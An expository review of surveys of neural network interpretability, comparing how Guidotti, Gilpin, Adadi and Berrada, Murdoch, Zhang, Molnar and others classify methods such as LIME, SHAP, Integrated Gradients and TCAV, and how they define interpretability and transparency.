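# Surveys of neural network interpretability: what they cover and how they classify methods

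## Background: the methods that surveys have to classify

An interpretability method is a procedure that gives a person an understandable account of some part of what a machine learning model does. Researchers have devised many of these methods for neural networks, and since about 2017 they have written dozens of reviews that try to classify them. Most of the reviews belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a wider field that covers every kind of model. These reviews tend to classify a method by whether it works on a finished model or shapes the model as it is built, whether it works on any model or only on one kind, and whether it explains one prediction or the whole model.

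A neural network is a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output, called its activations, to the next layer. The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each possible answer, or class. People call a network a black box even when they can read every weight, because the weights are not in terms that a person can use. The image classifier AlexNet has 62 million parameters, but size alone does not explain the difficulty. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, count the source code of Linux as interpretable even though it is overwhelming. Unlike the weights, that code was written by people, in a vocabulary that programmers share. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond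 Feature Attribution*, similarly describe an interpretation as a map from the space of the model's internal states to the space of human concepts. People also call a model a black box when its owner, such as a bank, keeps it secret, so that an outsider can at best submit inputs and look at the outputs.

### The test cases

Surveys disagree most visibly about how to classify particular methods, so it helps to know the inputs and outputs of a dozen or so methods and how much access to the model each one needs.

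*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a model's prediction for a single input, such as a document. For a document, LIME makes many variants by deleting words at random and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The user gets a short list of words with their weights in the linear model. The procedure needs only the original model's outputs. In one demonstration, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

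SHAP also scores the features of a single input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts with the model's average prediction and adds the input's feature values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when its value is added, averaged over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for that input. The number of feature subsets doubles with each additional feature, so users normally estimate the scores. Lundberg and Lee describe several ways to do this, which require different levels of access to the model. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs, while Deep SHAP passes scores back through the layers and needs the network's internals.

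Gradient saliency takes an image and a class and returns a map of how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) measured this sensitivity with the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. A single backward pass through the network gives the rates for all the pixels, if the user can differentiate the model.

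Gradients can mislead, however. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives x a score of zero, even though the output depends only on x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, also uses a neutral baseline input, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x scores 1, which equals the change in the output. With many features, the scores sum to that change. The method needs 20 to 300 calls to the network instead of one.

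DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), likewise compares an input with a reference input and returns scores that sum to the difference in output. It compares each neuron's activation on the two inputs and propagates the differences back layer by layer under fixed rules. This takes one backward pass and requires access to all the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps.

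Methods that produce the same kind of output can also give conflicting results. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while a Shapley calculation of the kind behind SHAP attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

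A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a particular decision to have another outcome, and it contains no scores. For example, a bank that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 would have granted it at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual as a change in the values of some variables, with all others held constant, that yields a different result. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though several different counterfactuals may serve an applicant better than the nearest one alone. A search for the nearest change needs only the model's outputs, not its internals, but can also use gradients where they are available. Wachter and colleagues claimed at the time that their proposal fell outside every existing taxonomy of explanations.

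TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) checks whether a concept the user chooses matters to a network's output, for instance whether stripes matter to its recognition of zebras. The user supplies photographs of striped things, random photographs and photographs of zebras. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the striped photographs from the random ones by their activations in a chosen layer, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's vector. They then test, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step in that direction raises the network's zebra score. The concept's score is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. Since random photographs also yield a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The method requires access to a layer's activations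 and to gradients, but does not change the network.

Influence functions explain a prediction by estimating how much it would change if a given training example had been absent, which produces a ranking of the most helpful and most harmful examples. The user needs the training set and the model's gradients. Prototype networks also explain by example, but the designer has to build in a layer of prototypes before training, so the method can't be applied to a finished model. The network learns the prototypes during training and classifies each input by its closeness to them, and users can inspect the learned prototypes.

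Rule extraction takes a trained network and returns if-then rules or a decision tree. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods. The first examines the weights to find combinations of inputs that are enough to activate a neuron. The second uses the network only to label examples, then gives these to an ordinary rule-learning program. The first method soon needs a lot of computation, because a rule may require, forbid or ignore each of n yes-or-no inputs, which gives 3ⁿ combinations to search. Most rule extraction techniques date from the early period of neural network research, when datasets were small, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single decision tree could faithfully imitate a modern deep network.

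The remaining methods examine what happens inside the network. Network dissection uses a network's activations on images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. For each unit, it finds the image regions where the unit is strongly active and measures their overlap with the regions marked for each concept (the shared area divided by the combined area). A unit whose active regions coincide with cars gets the label "car".

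Probing also requires activations, along with inputs already labeled with the property of interest, such as the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict the property from the activations and reports its accuracy. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but not whether the network uses it.

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders and activation patching together to study language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each of the language model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers look at the inputs that trigger an entry and try to work out what it represents. In activation patching, they run the language model on two inputs, copy an activation (or a dictionary entry's contribution to it) from one run into the other, and measure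 how the output changes. They can therefore use patching to test whether the entries found by the autoencoder affect the output. Using both methods requires being able to read activations and overwrite them during a run.

### Trees and axes

A tree taxonomy places every method in exactly one branch. The alternative is a set of axes, each of them a separate question that one can put to every method. LIME, rule extraction and gradient saliency show how much depends on the choice. Suppose that a tree branches by how a method works. LIME and rule extraction then share a branch, because both fit a surrogate model, that is, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. Gradient saliency goes in another branch with the methods that trace a score back through the network. Two separate questions group the methods differently:

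| Method | What does it explain? | What does it return? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | One prediction | Scores for features |
| Rule extraction | Usually the whole network | If-then rules |
| Gradient saliency | One prediction | Scores for pixels |

LIME now matches gradient saliency in both columns and rule extraction in neither. Zhang and colleagues criticize a 2018 survey by Gilpin and colleagues for putting linear surrogates and rule extraction on the same branch, as proxy methods. Both methods do imitate the network, so grouping them is not a mistake, and "how does it work?" could serve as a third axis. But a tree separates methods by their answers to the first question, which obscures any similarities in their answers to later ones.

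Classifying methods along axes also exposes gaps. Zhang and colleagues sort the literature along three axes and suggest the combinations with few entries as topics for future research. However, a combination may be empty because few methods could fit it, since the axes are not fully independent. By their own account, an explanation of what a hidden neuron responds to is by definition an explanation of the whole network, so a method's position on one axis largely determines its position on another. Surveys still use trees partly because a review has to discuss its methods in some order. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, observe that some taxonomies serve merely as a chapter plan.

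### Why the reviews multiplied

Interpretability research and reviews of it both predate 2017. Researchers had summarised the rule extraction literature by 1998, and Schwalbe and Finzel trace the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper. They credit its later popularity to a programme of that name run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Their source for this is a 2018 review, but the DARPA paper they cite appeared in 2019, so the programme's earlier publicity presumably popularised the term. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without much loss of performance, and it proposed three strategies that already formed a small taxonomy: adding other techniques to deep learning so that it yields richer representations, building models that are interpretable from the start, and inferring an explainable model from another model's inputs and outputs.

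European law was another motive for interpretability research. The General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and many authors interpreted it as giving people subject to automated decisions a "right to explanation". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had argued that the regulation contained no legally binding right of this kind, and that even a binding one would cover only decisions that were fully automated and had legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute did little to reduce demand for interpretability. Zhang and colleagues still list the right among the legal requirements for interpretability, and Schwalbe and Finzel report that researchers and companies responded to the regulation with new frameworks that stressed accountability.

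Meanwhile, the number of methods grew. Schwalbe and Finzel describe an "exponential boost" in research interest, citing four earlier reviews but giving no yearly counts of their own. A literature study by Vilone and Longo covered 53 reviews in 2020, and Schwalbe and Finzel examined more than 50 a year later. They single out five of these for their detailed lists of the properties by which methods differ. Each of the five includes some properties that the other four leave out.

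## The surveys that became standard references

Three of the reviews that later authors treat as reference works appeared in 2018. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) covers methods for explaining classifiers of every type. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) covers only deep networks, because Gilpin and colleagues thought a review of everything "intractable". In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) tried to map the whole explainable AI (XAI) literature. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives criteria for choosing a method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) is a long survey that treats explanation as one part of "responsible AI", alongside fairness and accountability. Zhang and colleagues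 (2021) again focused on neural networks. The seventh standard reference is Molnar's textbook, also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which first went online in 2017.

| Survey | Models covered | Literature | Top-level scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Any classifier | 54 methods in the summary table; no stated search | Four problems: model explanation, outcome explanation, inspection, transparent design |
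| Gilpin and colleagues | Deep networks | 87 references; no stated search | Processing, representation, explanation-producing networks |
| Adadi and Berrada | Any | 381 papers, from a keyword search | Intrinsic or post hoc; global or local; model-specific or model-agnostic |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Any | A few methods in detail | Model-based or post hoc, with three criteria for choosing |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Any | About 400 references | Transparent models or post hoc techniques |
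| Molnar | Any, mostly on tabular data | Standard methods, one chapter each | Interpretable models; local and global model-agnostic methods; neural networks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neural networks, few of them recurrent | 59 papers in the overview table; no stated search | Passive or active; type of explanation; local to global |

If a survey doesn't describe its literature search, readers can't tell whether a missing method fell outside the classification scheme or was overlooked. This matters most for Zhang and colleagues, who draw conclusions from the gaps in their table.

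### Sorting by the problem to be solved

Guidotti and colleagues classify methods first by the problem they solve, and define each problem by its starting point and desired result. In the model explanation problem, one starts with a black box and a dataset, and the goal is a simpler predictor, such as a decision tree, that imitates the black box everywhere. The outcome explanation problem has the same starting point, but the predictor only has to account for the decision on one record. In the inspection problem, the goal is a picture or text that shows how the black box behaves, such as a plot of how the output changes as one feature varies, rather than a predictor. In transparent design, one starts with only a dataset and trains a model on it that people can understand directly.

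Guidotti and colleagues use two measures of success when one predictor imitates another. Accuracy compares the imitation's predictions with the true answers. Fidelity is calculated the same way, but compares them with the black box's predictions. The two can differ. Suppose that a network decides 100 loan applications, yes or no, and gets 90 right, and that a decision tree agrees with the network on 80 of them. The tree's fidelity is 80%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of the 20 disagreements are on applications the network got right. A tree with high accuracy and low fidelity may model loans well but explain the network badly.

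Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by "explanator" (such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a salient mask over an image), then by the type of black box and the type of data. Their summary table lists 22 methods for model explanation, 7 for outcome explanation, 13 for inspection and 12 for transparent design. Forty of the 54 work only on tabular data. The formal definitions don't fit all the entries. A solution to the outcome explanation problem is supposed to include a predictor that imitates the black box, as LIME's does, but five of the seven methods in that group return a mask that highlights parts of an image or text. A mask can't predict anything, so fidelity, as defined above, doesn't apply to it.

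Gilpin and colleagues write in their survey that most of the methods Guidotti and colleagues review apply to neural networks. This matches Guidotti and colleagues' summary table only if one includes the methods that work on any model. Of the 54 methods in the table, 19 were designed for neural networks and 12 for any model. The rest explain support vector machines (an older type of classifier) or ensembles of decision trees, or are themselves transparent models.

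Gilpin and colleagues use fewer categories and base them on what a method explains about a network. An explanation of processing shows why a certain input led to a certain output, and they compare it to tracing a program as it runs. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, and they compare it to describing a program's data structures. The third category is networks designed to be easier to explain.

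Processing and representation differ partly in scale. ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single image. To explain its processing, one has to reduce these to something manageable, either by building a simpler proxy or by highlighting the small part of the computation that matters most. But ResNet has only about 100 layers, so one can study what passes through each of them. Gilpin and colleagues divide explanations of representation into those that concern whole layers, single units (such as network dissection), and directions that combine several units (such as TCAV).

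The category of explanation-producing networks is the least tidy. In the text it covers networks with attention (learned weights that control how much each part of the input contributes), networks trained so that each internal dimension stands for a separate factor, and networks that generate a sentence to justify their answer. The summary table also lists "human evaluation" there, which is a way to test explanations. Gilpin and colleagues say that this category and processing contain much more work than representation, and suggest that explanations of representation are rarer because they are harder to evaluate. Their table can't confirm the difference in the amount of work, because it lists kinds of method instead of papers, with three kinds under representation and four under each of the others.

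Their advice on testing is more useful. A proxy should match the network it stands for. Researchers can test an account of a layer or unit by using that part of the network for another task, or by planting a bias and checking whether the account exposes it. Explanation-producing networks are harder to judge, because a strange explanation may reflect bad reasoning or a bad explanation of good reasoning. A sensible explanation may also hide bad reasoning. People who rate explanations by how reasonable they sound will miss both problems.

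### The three familiar questions

Adadi and Berrada classify methods by three distinctions that most later taxonomies share: whether the model itself is simple enough to understand or is explained after training, whether the method explains the whole model or one prediction, and whether it works on any model or only on one kind. They found the 381 papers they review through a keyword search of bibliographic databases and preprints. They also review how researchers measure explanations and what psychology contributes, and they distinguish four reasons for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision, control a system, improve it, or discover something new from it. Of the 2018 surveys, theirs comes closest to covering the whole field, but it includes so many papers that it discusses each only briefly.

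Barredo Arrieta and colleagues base their main division on the first of these questions. They separate transparent models, such as linear regression and small decision trees, from post hoc techniques for models that are not transparent. They list six kinds of post hoc technique: text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, explanations by example, simplification and feature relevance. These overlap, since a local explanation can also be a visual one. They add a second taxonomy for deep learning, which extends the three categories of Gilpin and colleagues. A method for neural networks can therefore belong to both taxonomies, which are based on different principles.

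Molnar wrote his book for people who want to use the methods. He covers fewer of them than the large surveys do, but explains how each one works, with examples and a list of strengths and weaknesses. The order of the chapters serves as the taxonomy. Models that are interpretable by design come first, followed by model-agnostic methods, which he divides into local and global. Most of the book isn't specific to neural networks, but they have a separate part because they learn features in their hidden layers, which a method that uses only inputs and outputs can't uncover, and because they have gradients, which let some explanations take much less computation.

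### Criteria for choosing a method

Murdoch and colleagues also begin by separating models that are interpretable by design, which they call model-based interpretability, from post hoc methods. They divide post hoc methods into prediction-level (local) and dataset-level (global). Their survey became a standard reference because of its three criteria for choosing a method, called the PDR framework. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation is useful to a particular audience for a particular problem.

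The criteria show what someone gives up by choosing either side of the division. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It could use a checklist of five questions. Descriptive accuracy would be high because the checklist itself shows how it makes each prediction, but five questions may be too few to predict well. The hospital could instead train a neural network and apply a post hoc method to it. The method doesn't change the network's predictive accuracy, but its description of the network may be wrong. Relevancy then helps the hospital choose between the two. A doctor at the bedside may need only the two or three factors that matter for one patient, while an administrator may want to know which factors matter across the whole hospital.

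Murdoch and colleagues describe the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy as common but not universal. A simple model "can sometimes" predict less well on complex data, but when it predicts equally well, there is no trade-off. A greater weakness is that they define descriptive accuracy only in words, so the hospital knows what to aim for but not how to measure whether a post hoc description of its network is any good. Guidotti and colleagues' fidelity is a possible measure, but it compares only outputs. An imitation that gave the same answers as the network for different reasons would score well on fidelity while misdescribing what the network had learned.

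### A grid for neural networks

Zhang and colleagues developed the most detailed of the schemes that deal only with neural networks. They cover trained networks that classify or predict, and refer readers elsewhere for networks that generate images. They also leave out theoretical questions, such as why trained networks do well on data they have not seen. They criticise most earlier surveys for listing methods or offering a basic categorisation without a clear taxonomy. They propose three dimensions and classify every method along them.

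One dimension separates passive methods, which take a trained network as it is, from active methods, which change its architecture or training to make it easier to interpret. Active methods usually add a penalty to the training loss. Tree regularisation, for example, trains a decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions, and its penalty grows with the average number of decisions an input passes through in that tree. Training therefore favours networks that a short tree can imitate. Because the penalty must be differentiable and this number isn't, a small auxiliary network learns to estimate it from the main network's weights.

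Another dimension is the type of explanation. Zhang and colleagues rank four types by explanatory power, from highest to lowest: logic rules, "hidden semantics" (what a hidden neuron or layer responds to), attribution (a score for each input feature) and examples. They put rules first because rules are explicit, while the reader has to interpret the other types. For example, someone who looks at a saliency map has to supply the explanation "the network chose this class because it focused on that region".

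Rules come first in this ranking, however, because Zhang and colleagues hold that an explanation should ideally be a logical rule or something that can be turned into rules. A researcher looking for mislabelled photographs in a training set would get more from examples, which the ranking puts last. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a rule set is useless in practice if it is too complex. Their ranking therefore reflects how explicit an explanation is rather than how useful it is.

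The last dimension is the scope of the explanation, which runs from local to global. Zhang and colleagues treat this range as a gradual transition, with semi-local explanations, which cover a group of similar inputs, in between. Some methods combine many local explanations into a global one. Because the type of explanation and its scope both have an order, Zhang and colleagues can plot the literature as points in a three-dimensional space and look for sparse regions.

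Their overview table arranges the same information in a grid of 24 cells, based on two kinds of engagement with the network (passive and active), four types of explanation and three scopes. Ten cells contain no method. Half of the 12 active cells are empty, and the other six hold only 8 of the table's 59 papers. Five of the eight semi-local cells are empty. The passive methods that explain by example are all local and find training images that influenced a prediction. The active ones are all global and build learned prototypes into the network.

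Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected active methods, although they noticed more recent work filling this gap while they were writing. The count supports their conclusion, but individual cells are empty for different reasons. The cell for passive, local explanations of hidden neurons is empty because they treat such explanations as global by definition. They note in the table that researchers could easily adapt many local attribution methods to explain a hidden neuron's response to one input, so the tools already exist even if nobody had presented a method under that heading. The cell for passive, global explanations by example is empty because they covered only work on deep networks, though they mention a general approach for finding representative examples in the text. The cell for active, local rules looks more like a real gap. The definitions allow for a network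 trained so that a short rule explains each of its predictions, but the table has no such method.

The grid also explains why Zhang and colleagues criticize Gilpin and colleagues for grouping linear proxies with rule extraction, since the two usually differ in both type and scope. They say Gilpin and colleagues missed many of these differences, which is a little unfair, because that survey describes LIME's linear model as local and discusses linear proxies, decision trees and rule extraction under separate headings within processing.

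But their categories leave out scope, which causes trouble when they turn to evaluation. They recommend that researchers judge a proxy by how closely it matches the network near the input in question. This is the right test for LIME, but a decision tree meant to stand in for the entire network could pass it on a few inputs and fail on most of the others. A user who followed the advice could end up trusting a bad tree.

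Zhang and colleagues are also critical of Guidotti and colleagues, whose list of explanators, they argue, mixes explanations with the techniques that produce them.

### What later authors take from them

Reviews of earlier surveys usually focus on Gilpin and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Citation counts are a poor way to rank the seven surveys, because even citations per year depend strongly on a survey's age. Looking at what later authors use each survey for is more informative.

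Survey writers build on earlier surveys or criticise them. Gilpin and colleagues explain their categories partly by contrasting them with those of Guidotti and colleagues, which they call more finely divided. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues extend Gilpin and colleagues' scheme, and Zhang and colleagues criticise both of the 2018 schemes before offering their own. Many taxonomies also draw on a short 2016 paper by Lipton, which discusses concepts more than it catalogues methods. Zhang and colleagues' survey appeared too late to be included in Vilone and Longo's 2020 literature study, so its absence there doesn't reflect its standing.

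*Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French overview of methods with an application to insurance, takes one point from each of three standard references. It begins by citing Adadi and Berrada for the growth in publications over 15 years, Molnar for the lack of agreement about how to define or measure interpretability, and Murdoch and colleagues for an attempt at a precise definition.

The PDR framework has spread furthest beyond computer science. *A New Causal Rule Learning Approach to Interpretable Estimation* (2023) presents a method for estimating how a treatment's effect differs between people, and marks on a diagram of the framework where the method contributes. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* uses the framework's three criteria for a similar medical problem. Singh, who co-wrote the 2019 survey, and colleagues apply the framework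 to cell biology, cosmology and the classification of skin cancer in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021). They add that a more relevant interpretation need not reduce predictive accuracy.

The terms have changed somewhat. For Murdoch and colleagues, relevancy depends on the audience and the problem, whereas in the subgroup paper it means that the audience can reasonably understand the results. These are different requirements, since a patient may understand an explanation that is of no use to them.

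The meaning of predictive accuracy has shifted in a similar way. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* takes descriptive accuracy from Murdoch and colleagues and gives it three formal definitions, making the original concept more precise. But it also treats predictive accuracy as a property of the predictions that an explanation produces, and links it to fidelity as Guidotti and colleagues define it. In the original framework, predictive accuracy compares the model with the data, and no explanation is involved. Fidelity compares an imitation of the model with the model itself, so it is closer to descriptive accuracy. Readers of later papers therefore need to check which comparison is meant by each term.

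### Updates and gaps

Molnar's book is the only one of the seven that has been revised repeatedly, and its third edition came out in 2025. Some of the other authors have since contributed to new surveys. In 2021, Guidotti and two of his co-authors joined Bodria and others in writing a survey that covers more than 60 recent or widely used methods and compares some of them on benchmarks. In 2023, Guidotti and three of Barredo Arrieta's co-authors worked on a survey by Ali and colleagues about what XAI still needs to make AI trustworthy. Neither is a new edition of an earlier survey, so anyone who cites the original surveys is still relying on descriptions of the literature from when they were published.

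The 2018 surveys omit methods that are now routine. The summary table in Guidotti and colleagues' preprint includes LIME and Integrated Gradients but omits SHAP, TCAV, influence functions and counterfactual explanations, all of which date from 2017. Gilpin and colleagues include TCAV but not the other three. They also wrote before the dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a network's output. They noted that designers do not train attention to provide explanations, but still made it one of the main entries in their explanation-producing category.

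A larger gap is that all six papers predate the work with sparse autoencoders and activation patching on large language models. Sparse autoencoders could fit Zhang and colleagues' category of hidden semantics, since they help describe what an internal feature responds to. Activation patching fits less well, because it measures how an internal component affects the output, and none of their four types of explanation covers that. Even the third edition of Molnar's book has no chapter on either technique. Its part on neural networks covers learned features, saliency maps, concepts, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) and influential training instances. Researchers who want a survey of methods for studying the inside of a network need more specialised reviews, such as the one Räuker and colleagues published in 2022.

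## What surveys mean by interpretability, and what they leave out

The standard surveys do not share a definition of interpretability, although several start from the same one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) used a dictionary definition of "interpret" to define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They conceded that they had no formal definition of an explanation, but they cared more about testing, because researchers had been relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". In one proposed test, people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output.

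Guidotti and colleagues adopt this definition and add that an explanation must be an accurate proxy for the decision maker as well as comprehensible. The original wording doesn't explicitly require accuracy, so read literally, it would cover a bank that gave every rejected applicant the same clear but invented reason.

Zhang and colleagues also keep the wording, but define "explanations" and "understandable terms". They say explanations should ideally be if-then rules, and the terms should come from knowledge of the task. For an image classifier, the terms are image patches or concepts such as colours and textures, not pixels. For a language task, they are words, not the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. In genomics, they are motifs, which are short recurring patterns in a sequence.

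*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method, rather than interpretability as a property, as any process that characterises the computations of an AI system "in human-understandable terms". This shifts the emphasis from decisions to computations. A counterfactual explanation may show a loan applicant exactly what to change, but it reveals very little about how the model computed its answer.

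### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) doubts that interpretability is a single concept. He notes that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that the motivations given for interpretability sometimes conflicted. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. People give post hoc explanations when they justify a decision, even though nobody can trace the decision through their brains.

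He then distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep networks come with no such guarantee.

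Lipton admits that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but suggests that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Even three orders of magnitude is a wide range, equal to the difference between a model with ten features and one with ten thousand.

He lists four post hoc approaches: text explanations, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example. These categories overlap; for instance, he discusses saliency maps as local explanations, but they are also visualisations.

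Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, later adopted Lipton's three kinds of transparency but arranged them as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. Suppose a bank publishes a short formula whose three inputs are labelled only A, B and C. Anyone can calculate the result, but nobody outside the bank knows what the inputs mean, so the formula is simulatable without being decomposable. The levels also hide a trade-off that Lipton describes. A linear model is algorithmically transparent, but to perform as well as a deep network it often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make it less decomposable.

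The meaning of algorithmic transparency has also changed. Lipton used the term for how a model learns, but two later surveys use it for how a finished model makes a prediction. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure a model uses to generate its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which credits its categories partly to Lipton, applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open.

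### Interpretable and explainable

Zhang and colleagues use "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" as synonyms, and Guidotti and colleagues do the same with "interpretability" and "comprehensibility". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of how explanations help people make decisions with AI, notes that researchers have often used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

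Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes interpretable models from explanations. An interpretable model is usually one whose form the designer has constrained so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. The designer might allow only a few variables, or require that the predicted risk never falls as a certain variable rises. An explanation, as researchers commonly use the word, is a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. In Rudin's terms, a network with a LIME explanation is explained but not interpretable. She thinks no definition of interpretability can serve every purpose, because the constraints that help in one domain may not help in another.

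Gilpin and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they treat "interpretable" as the weaker claim, while Rudin treats it as the stronger one. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that they consider interpretability one part of explainability, because an account that people can understand may still describe the system inaccurately.

Schwalbe and Finzel make finer distinctions. A model is explicable if people can inspect its properties, and explainable if they can also understand its reasoning or the evidence for its decisions. Transparency requires a mechanistic understanding of how the model behaves. Interpretability requires that someone can explain the model's decisions and that people understand what the model is for. For example, a scoring system is transparent, but not interpretable, to an employee who can follow every rule without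 knowing whether the score measures a customer's risk of default or likely profit. Comprehensibility also requires interaction, such as exploring the explanation step by step or correcting the system. These definitions therefore separate interpretability from comprehensibility, which Guidotti and colleagues treat as the same thing.

### Four test cases

The definitions differ on whether the Linux source code, a very deep decision tree, a linear model with thousands of features, and a large neural network with public weights are interpretable. Zhang and colleagues call the first three interpretable, while acknowledging that a person couldn't simulate them quickly.

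| Case | Are the terms understandable? | Can a person simulate all of it? | Can a person follow one result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux source code | Yes, to a programmer | No | Usually only in part |
| Very deep decision tree | Yes, if the features are | No | Often |
| Linear model with thousands of features | Yes, if the features are | No | Not by hand in a short time |
| Large network with public weights | No | No | No |

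The best argument for calling the Linux code interpretable is that nobody has to read all of it. Programmers divided it into files and functions with meaningful names, so an engineer investigating a fault can go to the relevant part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that such structure matters because rules, hierarchies and other abstractions can limit how much a person has to process at once. The argument against is that a person can understand any part of the code without understanding the whole. Someone who needs to know that the system will never do a certain thing may have to consider the interactions between many parts, and the code is too long for one person to keep in mind.

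The decision tree shows that simulatability has two meanings. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, or just over a million. Nobody could examine them all, but any single prediction requires only 20 answers. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. The tree is too large to be simulatable in the first sense, but it arguably is in the second.

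But even one path may be too long. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about five to nine items at once, and a rule with 20 conditions is well beyond that. Guidotti and colleagues say that very deep trees are much harder to study path by path, and report that researchers commonly use depth as a rough measure of complexity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

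For the linear model, Zhang and colleagues add the condition that the inputs must be interpretable. If they are, each weight shows how much the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. A single weight can be informative even when there are too many to read. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it could have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive. In a linear model, a doctor could spot this mistake from one weight without simulating the model.

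But a weight can be hard to interpret because it depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model predicts the risk of flu from features including vaccination. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without them, vaccination may partly indicate that a patient is vulnerable, and so appear to raise the risk. A doctor would have to check the other features to interpret this one weight, which is a lot of work when there are thousands. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

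Rudin calls a model a black box if it is either secret or too complex for people to understand, so a complex network remains one even after its weights are published. In Schwalbe and Finzel's terms, publication makes the network explicable but not explainable. It could count as algorithmically transparent in the newer sense, because its whole calculation can be inspected, but Lipton uses deep networks as his example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

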